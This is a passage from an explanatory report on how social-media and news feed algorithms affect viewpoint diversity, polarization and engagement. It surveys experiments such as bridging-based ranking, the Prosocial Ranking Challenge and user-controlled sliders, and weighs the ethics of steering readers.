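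This evidence is suggestive but comes from small groups. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed, and captured the final feeds of only 599 participants in total. People had also chosen their original feeds, and those who chose a chronological one were older and better educated. They may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as how much they like to be in control. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits didn't change the results. The shift in opinion seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

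Neither of X's feeds is clearly better for widening what people read. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, which had more entertainment. But among the political posts shown to Democrats, 9.3% were conservative in the algorithmic feed, compared with 5.4% in the chronological one.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates what would happen if everyone had a chronological feed. Users retweeted 1.5 fewer posts each on average, although engagement rose in about a third of the months simulated. They also spread their retweets more evenly among the prominent accounts they already retweeted. The simulated users couldn't see any other accounts, so the model can't predict whether a chronological feed would lead people to new ones.

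### Ranking by agreement between opponents

A platform can also keep ranking posts by algorithm but change which posts the algorithm favours. Most feeds favour posts that are likely to get a reaction, and a post can get plenty of reactions by pleasing just one side. Bridging-based ranking instead favours posts that people on opposing sides both value.

In the simplest version, the platform estimates how much each side values a post, then ranks posts by the lower of the two scores, highest first. Strong support from one side then can't make up for dislike on the other. The table shows three invented posts about the minimum wage, scored from 1 to 5.

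| Post | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke about greedy employers | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| A café owner explains what the rise would cost | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A rant about lazy workers | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Ranking by the average puts the joke first. A feed personalised for Dana, who supports the rise, would probably do the same. Ranking by the lower score puts the café owner's post first, although neither side especially likes it.

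The best-known use of this idea is Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Users write notes and rate each other's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and the public sees a note only if its score is high enough (*Auditing the Auditors*, 2026). X launched the system in 2021 as Birdwatch, and other researchers later extended its method to ranking in general (*Two Fault Lines*, 2026). Meta modelled its own notes on X's (*Community Notes*, 2025).

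The software has no party labels for the raters, so it infers their positions from how they rate. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula for the rating it expects rater u to give note n:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is. The rater's position is fᵤ and the note's is fₙ. Their product is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The software chooses the values that best fit all the ratings. The product accounts for praise that a note gets merely for being on the rater's side, so iₙ measures what *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes as helpfulness beyond what viewpoint and leniency explain. X shows the note publicly if iₙ is at least 0.40.

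Suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and each rater's position is either +1 or −1. Ninety raters at +1 find note A helpful and ten at −1 don't, so its average rating is 0.9. Fitting both groups requires 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 and 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0. This makes fₙ 0.5 and iₙ only 0.3, so the note stays hidden. Note B has a lower average rating, 0.8, but it is the same in both groups. Its fₙ is therefore 0 and its iₙ is 0.6, so X would show it.

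In practice, the software also penalises large values, five times as heavily for helpfulness as for position, so it takes a good deal of evidence for a note to be treated as helpful. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that this is like starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings that show no helpfulness. Note B would then need about 18 real ratings to reach 0.40.

The software gives each person a single position, although people's leanings can vary by topic. It also can't correct bias by omission, because it can only choose among the notes people have written. Even if it succeeds at selecting notes to attach to posts, that wouldn't prove that the same method works for a whole feed.

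A bridging feed also may not be more varied. Dana would see the café owner's post, but she might never see a forceful case against the rise if Democrats disliked it. A feed meant to show people their opponents' best arguments would need to include some posts that fail the bridging test.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

There is some evidence that ordinary ranking favours divisive posts. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, asked Twitter users how tweets made them feel about each political side. Users felt worse about the other side after reading tweets picked by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm than after reading tweets from a chronological timeline. These were immediate reactions, which might not last.

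*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether changing the amount of such material has a more general effect. The researchers ran a ten-day trial with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X, in the summer before the 2024 presidential election. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked every political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four features counted as polarising. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

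The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then moved polarising posts far down some people's feeds, which cut the number they saw by 91%. In a parallel experiment, it added polarising posts from people's own side, which raised the number they saw by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group.

People who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and either true effect could be close to zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because opposite changes had opposite effects. Oddly, a 91% cut and a 23% increase had effects of about the same size. The added posts may have had more effect per post because they all came from the reader's own side, or the similarity may be a coincidence.

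Participants who saw fewer polarising posts also felt less angry and sad while using the feed, though the survey afterwards showed no effect on emotions. Neither change to the feed significantly affected how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. Three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect of the extension, so they were probably not just giving the answers the researchers wanted.

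The treatment lasted only a week, and the final survey came the day after it ended, so the study could have missed the kind of fading that the Holliday review found. Participants also had to have a certain amount of politics in their feeds, and the effect would probably be smaller for people who see hardly any.

### Five algorithms on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tried several such changes for much longer. Stray and colleagues held a competition for algorithms that might improve social media, picked three winners and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, they tested all five on 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. A browser extension sent the first 50 or so posts on the page to the researchers' server, which altered the list and sent it back. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server and back, so that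 both groups' feeds loaded equally slowly.

Two of the algorithms only reordered posts and comments. One favoured those that a classifier rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. The other also moved down content such as insults, threats and moral outrage. The researchers call both algorithms "bridging", although both rank posts by how they are written rather than by whether both sides like them.

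"Diverse Approval" is closer to the method in the minimum wage example. It replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted would interest both parties. The model gave each post a score out of five for each party, and "Diverse Approval" used the lower score, which had to be at least 3. "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the feed with surprising posts, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. "Add News" inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets, a quarter left-leaning, half moderate and a quarter right-leaning, up to 15% of a person's daily posts.

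The table shows each algorithm's effects compared with the control group. Polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day. A negative number means less polarization, a worse experience or less time. A dagger marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | Polarization | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
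| Constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Constructive posts up, hostile posts down | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

For all five together, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The measure combines thermometer ratings with how comfortable people are having friends in each party. The gap between the parties' thermometer ratings narrowed by about 1.5 points from an average of 40, enough to reverse roughly two and a half years of its long-term rise in the United States. People also came to trust others in general slightly more. Their empathy for the other party, their support for political violence and their well-being didn't change measurably.

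The fall in polarization is small, and the evidence for it isn't very strong. The researchers had planned to combine the five algorithms, so they didn't pick this test after seeing the results. But polarization was one of ten main outcomes, and its p-value of about 0.02 wouldn't be significant after a strict correction for testing that many. The 1.5-point thermometer change isn't statistically significant on its own. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X before the trial, the effect on polarization shrank to 0.015 and could easily have been due to chance. Re-ranking may therefore have a larger effect on X than on other platforms, which would fit Piccardi and colleagues' result.

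Combining the algorithms also makes it hard to tell which of them worked. Only two of the five had significant effects on their own, and the differences among the five could be due to chance. The results give little support to bridging in the strict sense, because Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect. Poor scoring may be the reason, since the researchers did not systematically check whether the language model's predictions matched what Democrats and Republicans like.

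### Time, experience and knowledge

Four of the five algorithms appeared to increase the time people spent on X and reduce the time they spent on Facebook, while Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute a day, or about 17%. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms haven't necessarily found the ranking that holds people's attention best, so a feed could be better for society without hurting business.

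The paper's headline figures for all five algorithms are a rise of 0.32 minutes a day on X and falls of 0.37 on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. These figures may describe only the two reordering algorithms, because they are almost identical to the paper's combined figures for those two. A simple average of all five gives a rise of about 0.13 minutes on X and falls of 0.29 on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit.

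Likes, shares and other actions don't always rise and fall with time spent. Challenging Stereotypes raised them on X by about 0.8 a day, from an average of about two, while Diverse Approval lowered them by about 0.5. Add News had no significant effect.

People's experiences got slightly worse. The survey asked whether in the past two weeks they had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or come across things that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations, and the statistical evidence for this is stronger than for the fall in polarization. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, perhaps because news is often depressing and people dislike having their assumptions contradicted. Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts from accounts people had chosen to follow.

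Even Add News didn't improve people's knowledge of the news. The researchers tested this by showing participants five recent political headlines, some altered to be false, and asking which events had happened. One possible reason is that the algorithm matched its added stories to what each person already saw, so Dana might have got more match reports from reputable newspapers and learned nothing about Congress. Among participants who weren't Democrats, knowledge fell across the five algorithms, but this was one of many subgroup comparisons and could be due to chance.

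### Who took part, and for how long

About 17,000 people installed the study's extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 completed the final survey in January 2025. The early dropouts can't have been reacting to the new feeds, because the researchers didn't change any feed until at least two weeks after the person signed up. People in the treatment and control groups later answered surveys at similar rates, so dropout probably doesn't explain the result. But those who remained may be unusual. The researchers had to approach more than 250,000 people to find them, and 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

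The treatment was also weaker than "six months on three platforms" suggests. The extension worked only in a desktop browser, where participants spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites. Their phones showed the usual feeds. Three of the algorithms started only in October (late October on Facebook), so participants had used them for about three months by the final survey. Making the same change in a platform's phone app might therefore have a larger effect, though any harm to people's experience might also be larger.

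### What if the posts themselves changed?

All these experiments altered feeds for a small share of users, while the people who write posts carried on as before, and this could be their most important limitation. Suppose a columnist's angry posts about the minimum wage reach 20,000 people each and the calm ones reach 5,000, which gives the columnist a good reason to write angry posts. An experiment on a few thousand people scattered across the country would change those numbers by only a few readers. If the platform re-ranked everyone's feed and the numbers were reversed, the columnist would have a good reason to write calmer posts, and even readers with a chronological feed would see the difference.

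Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people gradually learn from ranking what kind of post spreads, so an algorithm could do serious harm over the years even if short experiments find that it barely changes anyone's beliefs. Munger, who writes the newsletter Never Met a Science, goes further and thinks audience feedback to producers is by far the largest effect of social media. Milli and colleagues likewise criticize the Facebook experiment because it couldn't detect changes in what people post.

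Stray and colleagues expect indirect effects to strengthen their results. Politicians and journalists might write more constructively if that won them an audience, and users who had become less polarised might share less divisive material. The researchers cite theoretical work and observed cases in which creators responded to algorithms, but their trial couldn't measure any of these indirect effects.

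Creators might also learn to write posts that the algorithm ranks higher without becoming any more constructive. The team had planned to reward nuance too, but dropped its nuance classifier after finding that it mostly responded to comment length. If a platform had used that classifier for everyone, people could have reached a larger audience by writing longer posts.

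## What does a wider diet cost in engagement and satisfaction?

A service that ranks articles by predicted clicks has to give up some predicted clicks to make its lists more varied. Suppose an app predicts that Dana has a 20% chance of opening each new football story and an 8% chance of opening each political one. Ten football stories should bring 2 clicks on average. If the app replaces three of them with political stories, the average should fall to 7 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.08 = 1.64 clicks, or 18% fewer. Computer scientists call this the accuracy-diversity trade-off.

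The predicted loss is unavoidable because the first list already had the highest possible predicted total. The actual loss could be smaller, and the varied list might even do better.

One reason is boredom. The app scores each story separately, but Dana may not want a sixth report on the same match. If her chance of opening a football story drops to 5% after the fifth one, the all-football list brings 1.25 clicks, compared with 1.34 for the mixed list.

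The predictions may also be wrong. The 8% figure might be based on a handful of political stories that the app once showed Dana, and if it is too low, the app can't correct it without showing her more of them. Some articles rank at the top because the model's predictions for them are too high, so replacing them reduces engagement less than the scores suggest.

### Settings that lose on both counts

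Some services have poor settings and could get both more clicks and more variety by changing them. This stops being possible on the "Pareto frontier", the set of settings where a service can't increase variety without losing clicks, or increase clicks without losing variety.

In the test of unfamiliar frames on Brazilian news readers, favouring familiar frames produced lower accuracy and less variety than ignoring frames, so no editor who cares only about those two things should do it. Moderately favouring unfamiliar frames increased variety but reduced accuracy somewhat, and the frontier between the two doesn't determine whether an editor should make that trade. In the Danish test, strongly favouring unfamiliar frames produced lower accuracy and less change than favouring them moderately, so the strongest setting was a mistake.

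The size of the trade-off also depends on the data, so a publisher can't infer its own from someone else's results. The random-walk recommender that Heitz and colleagues tested was far less accurate than click-predicting models on American news, but about as accurate on Danish news. On German news, it scored 0.550, while the three click-predicting models scored between 0.491 and 0.552.

### Do people prefer a varied list?

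More varied recommendations can increase satisfaction even as accuracy falls. In the classic study, *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005) asked more than 2,100 members of an online book community to rate lists of ten recommendations that gave different weights to variety. As that weight rose, accuracy on past ratings fell, but satisfaction increased until variety had about 40% of the weight, then declined. The benefit appeared mainly with one of the two recommenders tested. People choosing a novel may also want variety more than people checking the news.

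Two 2020 studies of the music service Spotify found different relationships between variety and engagement. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues found that people who listened to a wider range of music were more likely to stay with the service and to start paying for it. This is only a correlation, and people who love music may both listen widely and keep their subscriptions. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues ran an experiment on about 900,000 users. Some got podcast recommendations personalised to their tastes, and the rest got podcasts popular with people of similar age and background. Personalisation raised podcast streams by about 29% and reduced the variety of each person's podcasts by about 12%.

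The experiment gives a company reason to personalise more, but the correlation suggests that doing so might lose subscribers. Both could be true, since the experiment measured immediate listening and the correlation concerns loyalty.

News sites face a similar conflict. In *The Editor and the Algorithm*, Claussen, Peukert and Sen compared human editors with a personalised recommender at a German news site. The algorithm got more clicks on average but reduced the variety of what people read. Editors did better when the site had little data on a reader or when news was breaking. The researchers estimated that the best combination of the two could raise clicks by up to 13%, which suggests that a site using only one of them could improve either clicks or variety without reducing the other.

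### Three weeks or two years

Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, explains that platforms rank by predicted engagement because it makes people more likely to keep coming back, which the industry calls retention. Clicks therefore matter to platforms mostly as a means to retention, and a sensible company would accept fewer clicks today if variety helped it keep subscribers next year.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) has the best public evidence on how a wider diet affects engagement and satisfaction. It covers a day-long workshop with 18 people from universities, an institute and seven large platforms, along with published and leaked company experiments. A non-engagement signal is anything a ranking system uses besides predicted clicks, likes and viewing time, such as an item's quality score or users'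 survey answers.

In several of these experiments, the effect on engagement reversed over time. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than among users without the change. Facebook did the opposite, removing many quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

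Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms usually test a new feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Tests that short would have led YouTube to drop a change that helped in the long run and Facebook to keep one that didn't.

However, people don't always get used to a feed they find dull, so waiting longer may not restore engagement. Facebook users with a partly chronological feed spent 3% less time on the site after ten days, and their time was still falling when the test ended. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and years later they were seeing about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users.

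None of these experiments tested political variety. They show that a second goal can make up for the engagement it loses if it removes clickbait that people regret opening, which is different from adding an opposing column on the minimum wage. The closest evidence is an internal Facebook study from 2020, which found that comments that drew reactions from a politically mixed audience tended to be of higher quality than those that appealed to one side. Bridging-based ranking might therefore bring some of the same long-run benefit, but nobody has published a test long enough to show it.

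### What people click and what they say they want

A fall in clicks hurts the company, but readers may not mind it. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones in their feeds (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*). Each person judged the first ten tweets from Twitter's algorithm and the ten newest from accounts they followed, mixed in random order.

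People liked the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly more overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the political tweets it chose less, by 0.18. Those political tweets were also much angrier. Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm kept people on the site longer, so it held their attention with political material they said they would rather not see.

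Ranking by what people say they want might please Dana but narrow what she reads. Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of ranking by taking each person's 20 or so tweets and keeping the ten with the best ratings. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

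The simulation may exaggerate the problem. It drew on only 20 tweets per person, about half of which Twitter had picked to provoke a reaction, so there may have been few civil tweets from the other side to keep. When the researchers broke ties in the ratings by favouring less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. This suggests that a platform should combine people's stated wishes with another aim, such as civility or balance.

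Survey answers are also scarce. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts in their rankings, but most users never see one, so a model has to predict their answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. The practice may be rarer outside the largest companies. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the use of surveys for this purpose "far from pervasive".

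Surveys can still be useful. In a 15-day test on political posts, Facebook added a prediction of whether users would call a post worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. YouTube has asked people what was wrong with their homepage, and one possible answer was too few videos from new topics or channels. A news app could easily ask the same question to learn whether readers notice and mind a narrow selection, which it can't learn from click records.

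The kind of engagement matters too. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American X users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in their feeds. People followed accounts that broadly shared their values (average correlation 0.30), but the algorithm tended to promote those accounts' posts that expressed other values (correlation −0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

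Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but they also replied to posts that didn't, often to argue. Replies made up only about 7% of the reactions in the study, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Dana replies angrily to a rant about lazy workers, the algorithm may show her more rants, which would expose her to more of the other side but not in a useful form. The explanation is untested, and the evidence on reactions comes from just 149 people.

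### The price of removing toxic posts

Companies have some reason to fear that a better feed will cost them money. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of them. The extension hid text if software predicted that at least three in ten people would call it toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive others away. This removed about 7% of what the group would have seen.

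Time on Facebook fell by 9.2%, or 1.3 minutes a day. People saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent 22% more time on other websites, mainly other social media. The researchers estimate that the two companies lost about $440 in advertising revenue across all the participants. That is less than a dollar each, but it would be a large sum across hundreds of millions of users. The people whose feeds were filtered also wrote less toxic posts and comments, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

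To find out whether people missed the toxic posts, the researchers ran a second experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, even though they earned nothing for doing so. But there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read a hateful post again than a similar neutral one. They didn't ask for more money when a post contained swearing, and they found such posts more entertaining than clean versions. Curiosity can therefore lead people to read things that make them worse off, and a drop in clicks is a poor measure of how much enjoyment they have lost.

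Other experiments did not find a consistent drop in engagement. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts down people's feeds on X without measurably reducing the time they spent there, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge raised time on X but lowered it on Facebook. Piccardi's result may differ from the toxicity extension's because Piccardi's extension kept the posts in the feed, while the toxicity extension removed them without replacing them. A service that replaces hostile posts with something worth reading might lose less engagement.

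A change can do good by reducing use, though few companies would choose that remedy voluntarily. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a large experiment in which people shared fewer toxic posts, more because they viewed fewer posts overall than because they became less willing to share toxic ones.

### Why few publishers run such systems

A newspaper has different reasons for caution. Its editors may well want a varied front page, but the paper has to build the system, and published research helps less than one might expect.

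Higley and colleagues, researchers at four American universities, spent two years building the POPROX newsletter. They had no record of their own readers' clicks when it started, so they trained their model on data from Microsoft's MSN News. The Associated Press labels its articles in detail, including their topics and the people they mention, but the MSN data has different labels, so the model could use only headlines. More elaborate models were no use because many rely on past clicks on each article, and a daily newsletter consists of articles that nobody has clicked yet.

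Simple features, such as letting subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics, turned out to be difficult to build. Many commercial apps offer such ratings, but the team found no research on news recommenders that used them. They had the model treat each topic's description as if it were a headline, and subtracted a score for topics people disliked from a score for topics they liked. They still judge the results largely by looking at them, which they call "taste-testing".

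Editorial judgement was harder still to build in. Many news apps put the day's top stories first and personal recommendations below. The Associated Press sends POPROX a top ten for each subject but no overall list, so software would have to choose the top stories. A newsletter with several sections would also be hard to evaluate, because the standard tests assume a single ranked list. Methods for improving diversity and fairness or reducing bias often work by re-ranking the same list, so a publisher can't simply combine them.

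Clicks are an especially poor guide to a newsletter's success because many subscribers read only the headlines. Higley and colleagues send a short weekly survey to learn what these subscribers think, but very few answer it.

Publishers that want to balance viewpoints face a shortage of data. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek examined 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested news recommenders, and 57% of them used the MSN dataset. Only 30% of its articles are classed as news; the rest cover subjects such as sport, food and lifestyle. The dataset puts all political news in one category, so a model can't learn from the categories whether a reader prefers stories about Democrats or Republicans. None of the four most popular public datasets labels the viewpoints in its articles, and all four contain little information about readers.

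The longest of the four covers three months, and none includes an election. This is a serious gap because a recommender may behave differently during one. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek cite a study of the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet, which found that the paper's recommenders increased the amount of soft news people read during a national election.

Competitions push research the same way. In 2024, Ekstra Bladet supplied the data for a contest that was supposed to address editorial values as well as accuracy. But the organisers chose the winner by how well each entry predicted clicks, and the entrants worked only on that.

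A publisher could collect better data itself, but it would have to record readers' politics, which many readers would dislike, and pay people to label viewpoints. It would then have little reason to share the results with competitors. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek argue that European governments should support public datasets because these governments have a legal duty to protect media diversity.

Small publishers also can't measure small losses in engagement. Suppose half of a newsletter's subscribers click something in a typical week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 47.5%, the publisher would need about 6,300 people in each group of an experiment. To detect a relative change as small as YouTube's 0.5%, it would need about 630,000. Most newspapers will therefore have to decide whether to widen their lists without knowing exactly how much engagement they would lose.

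Public-service broadcasters have more freedom to accept lower engagement and satisfaction, because their duty is to inform the whole public. At Sveriges Radio, the Swedish public broadcaster, editors score each news item for its importance, how long it will stay relevant and how well it serves the broadcaster's public mission. An algorithm uses the scores to order the items, so the software doesn't have to be taught what good journalism is. This takes some of an editor's time for every story, but it needs no data about anyone's politics. It doesn't guarantee a range of viewpoints unless editors give points for that.

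In 2023, the video platform Dailymotion announced a new home feed meant to let people "debate and confront their opinions". According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the feed re-ranks videos so that people who enjoy a topic also get videos that express a strong or different opinion about it. Keeping the topic the same is a sensible way to limit the loss of engagement, because people are more likely to watch an opposing view on a subject they already follow.

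## Who should decide how wide a person's diet is?

Critics of diversity-seeking recommenders argue that a news service shouldn't steer people towards views they didn't ask for. Defenders reply that every ranking steers people somewhere, so a service can only choose the direction and how open to be about it. The defenders are right that no ranking is neutral, but that doesn't settle who should choose the direction. Platforms and European lawmakers increasingly leave the choice to users, but this helps only the people who use the controls.

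### Is it paternalistic to widen someone's reading?

Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. Suppose Dana's newsletter drops a football story to make room for a column against the minimum wage rise, because its editors think the column would do her good. Dana is an adult who knows what she likes, and she could look for such columns herself. Under Helberger's liberal model of democracy, the editors should let her choose what she reads.

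The objection is weaker when readers can easily ignore what the service adds. Dana can scroll past the column and open any of the nine other stories. The editors may also be thinking of other people. Dana's vote affects what waiters earn and what cafés have to pay, so it matters to waiters and café owners how well informed she is. Sunstein's case for chance encounters is also based on what society needs.

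Anyone who defends wider feeds on the grounds of public benefit needs evidence of that benefit. In most of the experiments so far, wider feeds reduced hostility between parties slightly at best and hardly changed opinions. Effects this small might justify adding an article that people can skip, but not imposing a feed they can't refuse.

Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek trace part of the case for diversity to the right to receive information in human rights law. They also note the Council of Europe's concern that low income or disability shouldn't cut people off from varied news. But a right of access doesn't oblige anyone to read, so it supports making opposing columns easy to find more than putting them at the top of Dana's list.

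Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek also cite Vermeulen, one of the few authors to consider the reader explicitly, who emphasises balancing diverse exposure with user choice. A newsletter could do this by letting Dana control eight of its ten places and giving editors the other two. The principle rules out giving editors none of the places or all ten, but it doesn't determine whether they should have two or five.

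### If every ranking steers, is all steering acceptable?

A recommender that predicts clicks steers Dana towards football until politics disappears from her list. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who popularised nudging, defended it partly by arguing that choices always have to be presented in some way.

Clicks are a poor record of what people want, which weakens the argument that a click-predicting recommender takes its direction from Dana while a diversifying one takes it from somebody else. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, describes someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and the reader loses interest, but the feed may keep returning to the illness.

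This weakens the case for ranking by clicks, but it doesn't show that Dana wants opposing columns. Either assumption about her could be wrong, so asking her would be better than guessing.

The charge of manipulation, unlike that of paternalism, concerns a service's method rather than its motive. One test is whether readers would still accept the method if the service explained it to them. Moving an environmental story to the top of the page under the heading "Editors' choice" easily passes this test. Rewriting a headline about Jupiter's auroras to attract a technology enthusiast is more doubtful, because the reader may open the article expecting something it barely covers. Hiding every article's outlet, as the Swiss news app did, is reasonable in an experiment with volunteers but would be hard to defend in a commercial app that didn't tell its readers.

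Explaining the method may also make it less effective. If the newsletter labels the column as one it added to balance her reading, Dana may skip it for that reason. A service that leaves the label off to avoid this relies on her ignorance, which is what the critics object to.

### Who defines the political spectrum?

Even a completely open service has to decide what counts as a wide range of views. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek note that the right range may depend on each country's political perspectives and social groups, an assumption that researchers rarely state. A left-right scale built for the United States would be a poor fit for a country with eight parties. Views on a single issue can be just as hard to sort. An app might label articles on the minimum wage "for" or "against", but some people want to abolish the minimum wage, and others would rather top up low pay through the tax system.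 With only two labels, the app has to force these views into one of them or leave them out.

Liu, Shivaram and colleagues ran into this problem when they built a political news recommender for *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2024). They estimated each American participant's politics from answers to 11 statements, such as "Gun laws should be stricter than they are today." Their sample had 47 Republicans and 35 Democrats, but the initial recommendations leaned liberal on average. The researchers suggest that these Republicans may have held fairly liberal views, or that opinion had moved left since Pew Research published the survey behind the statements in 2017. The wording may also have contributed, because agreement was the more liberal answer to all 11 statements, so anyone inclined to agree with survey statements would have looked more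 liberal than they were.

A service can avoid defining a spectrum of views by matching the mix that publishers produce, but then it copies the imbalances of the press. In Türkiye, where the ruling party controls much of the mainstream press, its recommendations would mostly favour the government.

The neutrality objection therefore applies to every ranking, including one that ignores politics. It is most serious when readers can't go elsewhere. A newspaper that defines the political spectrum oddly will lose some readers to its competitors, whereas a government that imposed one definition on every feed would affect everyone. A dominant platform falls between the two, so it has good reason to publish its definitions and let outsiders test them.

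### Does every view deserve space?

Giving two sides equal space can mislead people when the evidence strongly favours one. Journalists call this false balance. For example, a list with five articles claiming that vaccines cause autism and five denying it would leave readers worse informed.

The minimum wage is a harder case because people disagree about both values and facts. Giving each side equal space suits the question of how to weigh a waiter's pay against a café's survival, which is about values. On the factual question of how many jobs a given rise would eliminate, a service should choose articles for the quality of their evidence, though good articles may still reach different conclusions because economists disagree too. A service that balances only by political slant can't treat the two questions differently.

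A service that excludes unreliable outlets may have to exclude more from the right, since most of the false stories on Facebook around the 2020 election had a conservative audience. If it starts with ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning outlets and removes two from the left and five from the right, it can still take half its stories from each side by using the five remaining right-leaning outlets more often. Conservatives might still object to the reliability standard, and reasonably so if the people applying it were all liberals. Using raters from both sides, as Ad Fontes Media does, partly addresses that objection.

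Minority views can disappear even from a carefully balanced list. Suppose disability campaigners complain that the proposed wage rise leaves out some disabled workers. The complaint isn't clearly left-wing or right-wing, few outlets cover it, and it would get almost no space if space were given in proportion to public support. *Teachable agents for end user empowerment in personalized feed curation* argues that platforms' one-size-fits-all designs marginalise people who don't conform to prevailing norms.

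Editors could reserve a place for such articles. Checking whether minorities themselves get the news they need is harder, because a service would have to record which group each reader belongs to and what they read. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek accept that privacy may sometimes outweigh diversity. Labelling the articles instead of the readers avoids most of the privacy risk.

### What happened when readers got sliders

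If designers can't be neutral, they could let readers choose the mix of content. Readers may welcome this. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 interview-style evaluation by Harambam, Bountouridis and colleagues, in which people were open to adjusting a recommender to get more diverse content.

Liu and colleagues tested how people use such controls. In late 2021 they recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants had to have voted in 2020 and to pass a short test of political knowledge. Of the 146 participants, 44 failed attention checks. Half of the remaining 102 had sliders and half did not.

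The recommender chose from 35,000 political articles on 11 topics, each with a slant rating from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative). It scored each article by the formula

0.4 × predicted chance of an upvote + 0.3 × topic match + 0.3 × slant match

where the two matches compare the article with the reader's profile. Everyone saw one article at a time and voted it up or down, or skipped it, until they had voted on 30, which took about an hour. Each vote retrained the prediction.

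People in the slider group could also see the average slant and the share of each topic among their 200 highest-ranked articles, and change both. Dana, for instance, could have shifted the slant of her tax articles to the right and asked for fewer articles about guns. The software opened the slider page after every five articles and after three downvotes in a row.

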